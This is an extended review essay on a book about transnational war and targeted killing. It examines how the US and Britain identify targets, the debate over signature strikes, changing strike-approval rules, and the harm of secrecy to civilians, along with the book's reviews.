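In chapter 7, McDonald separates a person's identity from the process of identification, in which officials use what they know to place that person in a legal category. Writers on the law of armed conflict often say that someone "is" a combatant or "is" a civilian, as though this were obvious. In a war between states, a uniform is usually enough to identify an enemy, so a soldier need not know the enemy's name. When people don't wear uniforms, their names, friendships and phone calls may be the only evidence of membership.

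Governments and lawyers also disagree about what the evidence has to show. In 2009 guidance, the Red Cross said that a person belongs to an armed group's fighting force only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. Everyone else loses protection from attack only during a hostile act, so a farmer who fights on some nights regains it when he goes home. Lawyers call this the "revolving door".

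The United States rejects the revolving door and uses a wider test. Under its *Law of War* manual, officers can identify members of a group by formal signs, such as an oath of loyalty, or infer membership from conduct, such as using the group's secret routes or travelling with its members. When McDonald was writing, the United States also did not presume that a person was a civilian in case of doubt, but the Pentagon added that presumption to the manual in 2023.

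Both tests have drawbacks. Kenneth Watkin, a critic of the Red Cross guidance, notes that it protects people who buy, smuggle and make weapons, as long as they do so outside specific operations. But a test that relies on inference makes it easier to mistake a relative or a driver for a member. Mignot-Mahdavi would tighten the rules on choosing targets by redefining the continuous combat function. McDonald does not choose between the tests, but he points out that the American one makes almost any kind of intelligence useful, because almost anything may bear on whether someone is a member.

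One person can also have several legal identities at once. Anwar al-Awlaki was an American citizen with constitutional rights, a Yemeni citizen and, in the US government's view, a lawful target. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben would say that the law had abandoned him. McDonald rightly disagrees, because al-Awlaki still fell under the law of armed conflict. McDonald thinks the president's real power lay in deciding which body of law to apply.

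### Personality strikes and signature strikes

In a personality strike, the attackers believe they know who the target is, while in a signature strike they don't know their targets' names and go by behaviour and associations, the "signature" of a fighter. They often build this signature from a pattern of life, a picture of someone's routines and contacts drawn from surveillance. Anonymous officials have given a few examples of signatures used in Pakistan, including training camps and convoys that look like those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders, according to ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen*.

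Signature strikes became common as the campaign grew. Zenko counts ten drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to the end of 2007, mostly aimed at well-known leaders. In mid-2008 Bush lowered the threshold for an attack, and about 250 strikes followed in roughly three years.

Many critics regard signature strikes as far worse than personality strikes. The journalist Glenn Greenwald ranks killing people without knowing their names high among the world's evils. McDonald thinks the gap between the two is "perhaps overstated" (page 11). Most people who die in wars are strangers to those who kill them. He says ordinary military activity is itself a pattern of life, since a column of tanks can be identified by what it does. In both kinds of strike, officials decide from incomplete information whether a person fits one of the law's tidy categories, and a name is just one kind of information that may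 help them.

In an invented example, 10,000 men live in a district and 100 of them are fighters. Analysts use a pattern of behaviour that flags 90 of the fighters and 1 per cent of the other 9,900 men, which is 99 men. About 52 per cent of the 189 men flagged are therefore not fighters. Even this small error rate produces more mistakes than correct identifications because the district has so many more non-fighters than fighters.

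The same pattern would work much better in a place where half of the 10,000 men were fighters. It would flag 4,500 fighters and 50 other men, so about 99 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. The same signature can therefore be reasonable for a training camp and terrible for a market town.

If the analysts in the first district learned the names of all 189 men, 99 of those names would still belong to men who are not fighters. But the names would let the analysts connect records from different times and sources, which might give them a second check. If that check were as accurate as the pattern and wholly independent of it, about 81 fighters and one other man would remain. A check that drew on the same phone records would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

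When a target's name is known, outsiders can also challenge the decision to target him, as al-Awlaki's father did when he sued before the strike. But knowing a man's name doesn't establish what he has done, which was the question in al-Awlaki's case, or guarantee that he is the person in the vehicle under attack. After missiles hit al-Harithi's vehicle, the CIA had to send an officer to collect forensic samples and confirm who was dead.

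McDonald is right that strikes on named people and signature strikes both rest on inference, and that naming a target does not prove his guilt. But the two may differ greatly in reliability. Officials have usually gathered a good deal of information about a man before they put his name on a list, whereas in a signature strike they may know only that the targets fit a pattern.

The way officials counted the dead made it hard to discover how often signatures were wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes a *New York Times* report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. If officials had killed all 189 men in the example and counted them this way, they might have recorded no mistakes.

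### Kevin Jon Heller's objection

In *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013) makes the best case against treating signature strikes as ordinary warfare. He examines each signature and finds that some clearly comply with the rule of distinction, while others break it or require evidence that the United States is unlikely to have before it attacks.

The UCLA International Institute (2013) summarised a lecture in which he set out two questions. One is whether the signature, if true, would make the person a lawful target. The other is whether there was enough evidence that the person was actually doing what the signature describes. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes. Of the roughly 14 signatures he had identified, the lecture covered these:

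| Signature | Heller's view |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful, though merely being armed is not enough |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful, but a mainly civilian compound only while in military use |
| Being a military-age man in an area of terrorist activity | Never lawful |
| Consorting with known militants | Never lawful |
| Travelling in a group of armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls | Never lawful |
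| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the act: supplying ammunition during fighting counts, but providing food or lodging does not |

McDonald can answer part of this, since he is explaining how American officials reason and does not claim that every signature is lawful. Some of the disagreement also comes from the American test of membership. Heller says officials may not kill a man for associating with militants, but the *Law of War* manual treats travelling with a group as evidence of belonging to it. McDonald would say that no one has the authority to settle which interpretation is correct.

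That reply does not address the question of evidence. Nearly all men in Yemen carry weapons, as Heller noted in the lecture, so a truckload of armed men is weak evidence of membership under any reading of the law. McDonald writes on page 192 that a signature strike is no different from any other use of force if the pattern satisfies the rules of engagement, the military's instructions on when to fire. But the government writes those rules and keeps them secret, so satisfying them does not show that the pattern was good evidence of membership.

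Heller also doubted that the evidence was usually thorough. Signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who were unlikely to attract months of expensive surveillance and were often in regions with few informants or intercepted calls. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) reports Reuters' finding that only 8 per cent of some 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organisers of the sort whose names officials could have known beforehand. It also reports an American official's claim in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. The official's claim suggests that signature strikes did kill real members of the network, but one can't tell how often they failed without knowing how many other people died in them.

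Even bereaved families may not learn which kind of strike the US carried out. Relatives of two Yemeni men sued the US government, but the appeals court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, records only their allegation that the men were collateral damage in a signature strike.

### The rules on approving strikes

In 2013 Obama adopted written rules for strikes outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities" (Siemion 2017, *Presidential Policy Guidance*). The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. The last requirement was much stricter than the rule of proportionality. But an official who mistook a civilian for a fighter could still be nearly certain that killing him would harm no civilian.

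Later presidents have repeatedly replaced the rules. Trump loosened them in his first term, giving agency heads the main responsibility for proposing and carrying out strikes, according to the ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill*. In October 2022 Biden largely returned to Obama's standards, as Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook* explains. Outside Iraq and Syria, his rules required the president's permission to strike suspected militants and near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, Kokotakis (2023) reports.

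The rules in force in 2026 date from Trump's first term. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) says that Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on January 30, 2025, and restored his earlier *Principles, Standards, and Procedures*. The next month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on airstrikes and raids and broadened the range of people commanders could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

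The White House also reports "no change" in 2025 to the criteria for deciding who is a lawful target under the 2001 authorisation. Both accounts can be true, because Obama and Biden had chosen not to attack many people whom their lawyers thought the government could lawfully kill. A president can greatly widen the range of targets by dropping that restraint, without changing the legal criteria.

Outsiders now have less chance of checking the results of strikes. In *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes*, Loucks (2026), a former State Department counter-terrorism adviser, finds that two American commands have stopped releasing information on whom they hit and how many people they kill. In January 2024 US Africa Command announced that a strike near Caad in Somalia had killed six al-Shabaab members and harmed no civilians. By March 2025, according to Loucks, it was announcing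 only that a strike had killed enemy combatants. He says no one outside the Pentagon can judge whether the strikes are lawful, and he does not claim that they are unlawful.

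## Consequences for civilians and allies, and how reviewers judged the book

People who live near the targets of American strikes have the most reason to want to know whom the United States is targeting. In chapter 8, McDonald argues that withholding this information harms them, even if the strikes are lawful and never physically harm them. He calls this harm "intangible," and it is probably the most original idea in the second half of the book.

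### How civilians protect themselves

The law of armed conflict protects civilians by placing duties on attackers, but civilians also protect themselves by leaving when they see soldiers or hear tanks on the road. McDonald writes on page 214 that the most protective thing about a battlefield is that it signals to civilians that they should run.

Strikes on individuals send no such signal. People in Pakistan and Yemen could sometimes see or hear the drones but could not tell whom they were following. The list of targets is secret, so villagers trying to stay safe would not know whom to avoid. The danger moves with the target, or as McDonald puts it, "The body becomes the battlefield" (p. 211). He borrows the term "non-obvious warfare" from Martin Libicki, who worried about states that cannot tell when someone is attacking them, and applies it to bystanders.

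McDonald's main example is Abdulrahman al-Awlaki, the sixteen-year-old son of Anwar al-Awlaki and, like his father, an American citizen. A strike killed him in Yemen in 2011 while he was at a barbecue with cousins and friends, mourning his father. Officials said the intended target was Ibrahim al-Banna, a member of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. McDonald accepts their account that the death was a mistake, and asks how the boy could have known he was in danger. The example is a little awkward because the United States had just killed the boy's father, which gave him more reason than most people to expect trouble, whereas a neighbor of al-Banna would have had no warning.

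McDonald accepts that civilians may face a much lower risk of death in this kind of war, but he objects that they lose control over that risk. This harm does not depend on how many bystanders die. Suppose an army is advancing on a town, and anyone who stays has a 1 in 50 chance of dying. A family that flees loses its home but escapes most of the risk. In a second town, drone operators are hunting a few men, and each resident has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in a strike. That risk is a hundred times lower, but residents can do nothing to reduce it short of leaving the region.

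He also thinks that obeying the law more strictly would make the problem worse, because it would push armed forces towards precise methods that civilians can't detect. Many militaries warn civilians before an attack, but by general practice they need not when the attack depends on surprise. That exception probably covers almost any attempt to kill someone who would flee if warned. McDonald objects that neither the law nor the just war tradition, the body of thought on when and how one may fight, accounts for this harm. He does not say that the practice is illegal, or even that it is immoral by the standards of that tradition.

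### Testing the argument

One reply is that older ways of fighting killed far more civilians, and McDonald agrees. He cites estimates that only 450,000 of the eight million deaths in the Thirty Years War were military. Even modern air campaigns have done much wider damage than targeted killing. NATO bombed oil refineries, bridges and railways in Yugoslavia in 1999, and Israel hit Lebanon's airports, ports and roads in 2006. McDonald concedes on page 216 that the loss of agency may look trivial next to missile strikes on wedding parties. He claims only that the rules of war do not cover this loss and could not easily regulate it, not that it is as serious as those deaths.

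That claim is modest enough to survive the comparison, but a visible war often gave civilians very little protection. Peasants in the Thirty Years War could presumably see armies coming, and millions of people died anyway. McDonald also says that long-range artillery and aircraft had been eroding the limits of the battlefield for a century before drones. He compares the fear in Pakistan with the fear of German rockets in wartime Britain, but Londoners knew that London was the target, and many families sent their children away. Targeted killing is therefore new more because the target is secret than because the missile arrives suddenly, and the argument is stronger in this narrower form.

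McDonald takes the relative lack of refugees from the American war as a sign that people cannot escape it. The lack might equally mean that most people thought the risk too small to justify leaving home. People did flee in large numbers from the Pakistani army's offensive in South Waziristan.

For field evidence, McDonald cites a report by researchers at Stanford and New York University. People living where drones operated in Pakistan told them that constant surveillance was "harrowing" because they always feared an attack. Kat Craig of the British human rights group Reprieve similarly said that the drone programme in Yemen was terrorising entire populations. McDonald considers the fear justified, though out of proportion to the actual danger. Both can be true, because people who can't tell who is at risk may all reasonably worry.

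The interviews are better evidence of fear than of lost agency, because people's fear of a danger doesn't always match their ability to avoid it. To test McDonald's claim directly, a researcher would need to ask what residents did to stay safe and whether it worked.

Restoring the warning is difficult, as Israel's "roof knocking" shows. The air force drops a loud but non-lethal bomb on a building so that residents can leave before the real attack. A United Nations report on the 2014 Gaza war found that one family did not understand the warning until a neighbour told them to flee. The scholar Janina Dill adds that a warning terrorises people who have nowhere safe to go. The method also works better against an ammunition store than against a targeted person, who can leave with everyone else.

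McDonald says it is "at least arguable" that states are responsible for the agency they take from civilians by fighting this way. His one practical demand is that a democracy admit where it is using violence once an operation has lasted months or years. This would tell people they were living in a war zone, but not which houses to avoid.

### The war on Islamic State

Chapter 9 moves from al-Qaeda to Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, the network that McChrystal's forces had spent years dismantling. The group broke with al-Qaeda's leaders, seized territory in Syria and Iraq, and declared a caliphate in June 2014. For McDonald, its rise shows a limit of war against a network, since survivors can regroup under another name. He compares the problem to banning synthetic drugs by their chemical composition, which an able chemist can evade by changing the recipe. The group's rise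 also counts against the hope that attrition would finish off al-Qaeda, because American officials had regarded its Iraqi branch as beaten.

The war against Islamic State was more open than the earlier one. The group held cities, and a coalition of 66 states opposed it. But by May 2016 the United States had carried out about 94 per cent of the coalition's strikes in Syria and 67 per cent of those in Iraq, according to figures McDonald takes from the monitoring group Airwars.

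Obama first justified the strikes by his constitutional powers as president, which by law allowed him to fight for only ninety days without Congress's approval. In September 2014 he also cited the 2001 authorisation, on the theory that Islamic State was the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, though Islamic State and al-Qaeda were by then openly hostile to each other. McDonald calls the theory "a stretch" and says the president was waging a war Congress had not approved.

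### A British targeted killing

On September 7, 2015, the British prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that a Royal Air Force drone had killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria on August 21. The strike also killed two other men in the vehicle, one of them British. McDonald describes the strike as, in effect, the first British targeted killing since the September 11 attacks.

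Parliament had voted in 2013 against military action in Syria, and it did not approve strikes on Islamic State there until December 2015. Until then, British forces could attack the group in Iraq but not in Syria. Cameron presented the strike that killed Khan as an exception. He told Parliament that Khan had been planning attacks on Britain, that there was no government in the area to work with, and that the strike was an act of self-defence separate from the coalition's campaign. Britain's letter to the UN Security Council added a justification that Parliament had not heard, the collective self-defence of Iraq.

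Britain had also justified targeted killing, but on different legal grounds. The United States relied on its continuing armed conflict, whereas Britain claimed a right to stop a particular man from carrying out particular plots. The British claim is narrower, but a government can make it without legislative approval for a war.

McDonald thinks the British process was worse. In the American one, officials and lawyers carried out long reviews, and the executive had to report to Congress. In Britain, Cameron and at least two other members of Parliament made the decision in a partial meeting of a cabinet sub-committee, and Parliament learned of it weeks later. The government kept the attorney general's advice secret. One parliamentary committee could study intelligence but not military decisions, while another could study military decisions but lacked clearance for the intelligence.

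To compare the United States with Britain, McDonald lists twelve elements of a targeted killing, from the relevant law to the final order to fire. He reckons the public knows seven of them for the United States and five for Britain. The difference is that the US government had explained how it defines a lawful target and what it does to stay within the law, and the British government had not. The public in both countries doesn't know what standard of proof officials apply or what evidence they have about the person they kill.

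McDonald's preference for the American system is reasonable as a judgement about 2016, but the comparison is uneven. Washington had had more than a decade and hundreds of strikes to develop its procedures, while Britain had carried out one strike. McDonald also says that American lawyers can "quickly" weed out bad opinions such as those on torture, though those opinions lasted long enough for interrogators to act on them. As McDonald acknowledges, journalists and court cases had to force the Obama administration to disclose its justifications, and openness obtained this way is easy to lose.

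### Allies who help without firing

In November 2015 two American drones killed Mohammed Emwazi, an Islamic State executioner, in Raqqa. A British drone was also there, and Cameron said the two countries had worked "hand in glove" to find him. McDonald asks whether releasing a laser-guided bomb is so different from pointing the laser. A similar problem arose when a few British pilots on loan to allied forces bombed Islamic State in Syria before Parliament had approved British strikes there. The government answered that they had been operating as members of another country's military.

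Shared intelligence is harder to trace to a strike than a targeting laser, because one phone number may be only a small part of the information that leads to the strike. Sharing it can still lead to court cases against allied governments, especially in Europe. Noor Khan, whose father died in a 2011 strike in Pakistan, brought a case against the British foreign secretary to make the government clarify its position on American strikes. German courts rejected an attempt to hold their government complicit in a strike in Yemen. McDonald thinks states bear some moral and political responsibility when they pass on information about people the United States is likely to try to kill, whatever conditions they attach, but he describes their responsibility in international law as murky.

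McDonald also thinks that concern about the spread of drones is misdirected. He cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that the United States helped Colombia run a targeted killing campaign against the FARC guerrillas without supplying any drones. It instead provided intelligence and kits that turned ordinary bombs into guided ones, according to the report. Such help is harder for other governments to detect than drone purchases.

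### Gyges and the problem of secrecy

The title of chapter 9, "Gyges' Knife", refers to a story in Plato's *Republic*. A shepherd named Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the king's wife and murder the king. Glaucon, who tells the story, thinks it proves that people behave justly only because they can't get away with injustice. Kaag and Kreps had used it to argue that drones tempt governments to use force by sparing them the consequences. McDonald is more concerned with secrecy, and asks how a democracy can ensure that people who kill for it in secret behave well. He presumably changed the ring to a knife because his subject is killing, though he doesn't explain the change.

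Plato argues that a just man would not misuse a ring that made him invisible. McDonald looks for more practical safeguards and has considerable faith in the journalists, lawyers and campaigners who track strikes using public information. When Kevin Jon Heller pointed out a flaw in the Obama administration's published legal reasoning, government lawyers paused to check that it didn't destroy the government's authority to carry out the killings, but the campaign continued.

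McDonald describes the United States as "a democracy functioning as normal" (p. 247), because about two-thirds of Americans supported drone strikes on extremists and both parties had accepted the war. In the afterword he predicts that the concept of transnational war will last, because more cross-border groups will violently challenge states. He also says that terrorists do not threaten the existence of the United States or Britain, and that governments should publish the legal frameworks under which they use force.

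McDonald wants "better them than us" replaced with a "wider proportionality" (page 250). This seems to mean that states should weigh harms such as the loss of civilian agency, but he says in chapter 8 that weighing them against deaths and injuries is difficult, if not impossible, and he does not resolve the problem.

### Reviews and endorsements

The independent responses to the book are brief. A review in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, called it "thoroughly researched, balanced, and well-written" and recommended it to military officers and defence scholars. This praise comes from an extract that Hurst uses to promote the book, so the lack of criticism is unsurprising.

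The geographer Derek Gregory announced the book on his blog, Geographical Imaginations, in a post titled *Transnational war and international law*. He writes that the book stands out in a crowded field for its attention to how law and violence are entangled, and for its interest in individuation. He has reservations about the publisher's statement that the United States "thinks of itself as upholding the rule of international law", and cites the historian Patrick Hagopian, who argues that the country polices a system of law from which it reserves the right to exempt itself.

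McDonald can partly answer Hagopian, because he is describing what American officials believe and rejects the idea that law is merely a veneer for political decisions. But a government that is sincere about following the law can still gain a great deal from interpreting it itself. McDonald also says that the United States can interpret international law without much fear of formal censure, which is close to Hagopian's complaint.

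Other scholars disagree about how far technology drives targeted killing. Archambault (2018), in *Targeted Killing, Technologies of Violence, and Society*, compares Ian Shaw, who treats the drone as a "geopolitical actor", with Kyle Grayson, who argues that liberal culture and politics made targeted killing possible. Archambault thinks Shaw overstates the role of machines. McDonald is closer to Grayson because he explains the use of drones largely by American legalism, though he also treats databases and live video as important.

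Hurst also prints three endorsements of McDonald's book. Christopher Coker, a professor at the London School of Economics, predicted it would be required reading for years. David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said both supporters and opponents of targeted killing would find arguments that challenged them. Frank Ledwidge, who has written on law and insurgency, said no earlier book on drones had dealt effectively with targeted killings and the law. Ledwidge's claim is generous, because Markus Gunneflo's *Targeted Killing: A Legal and Political History* had come out the year before.
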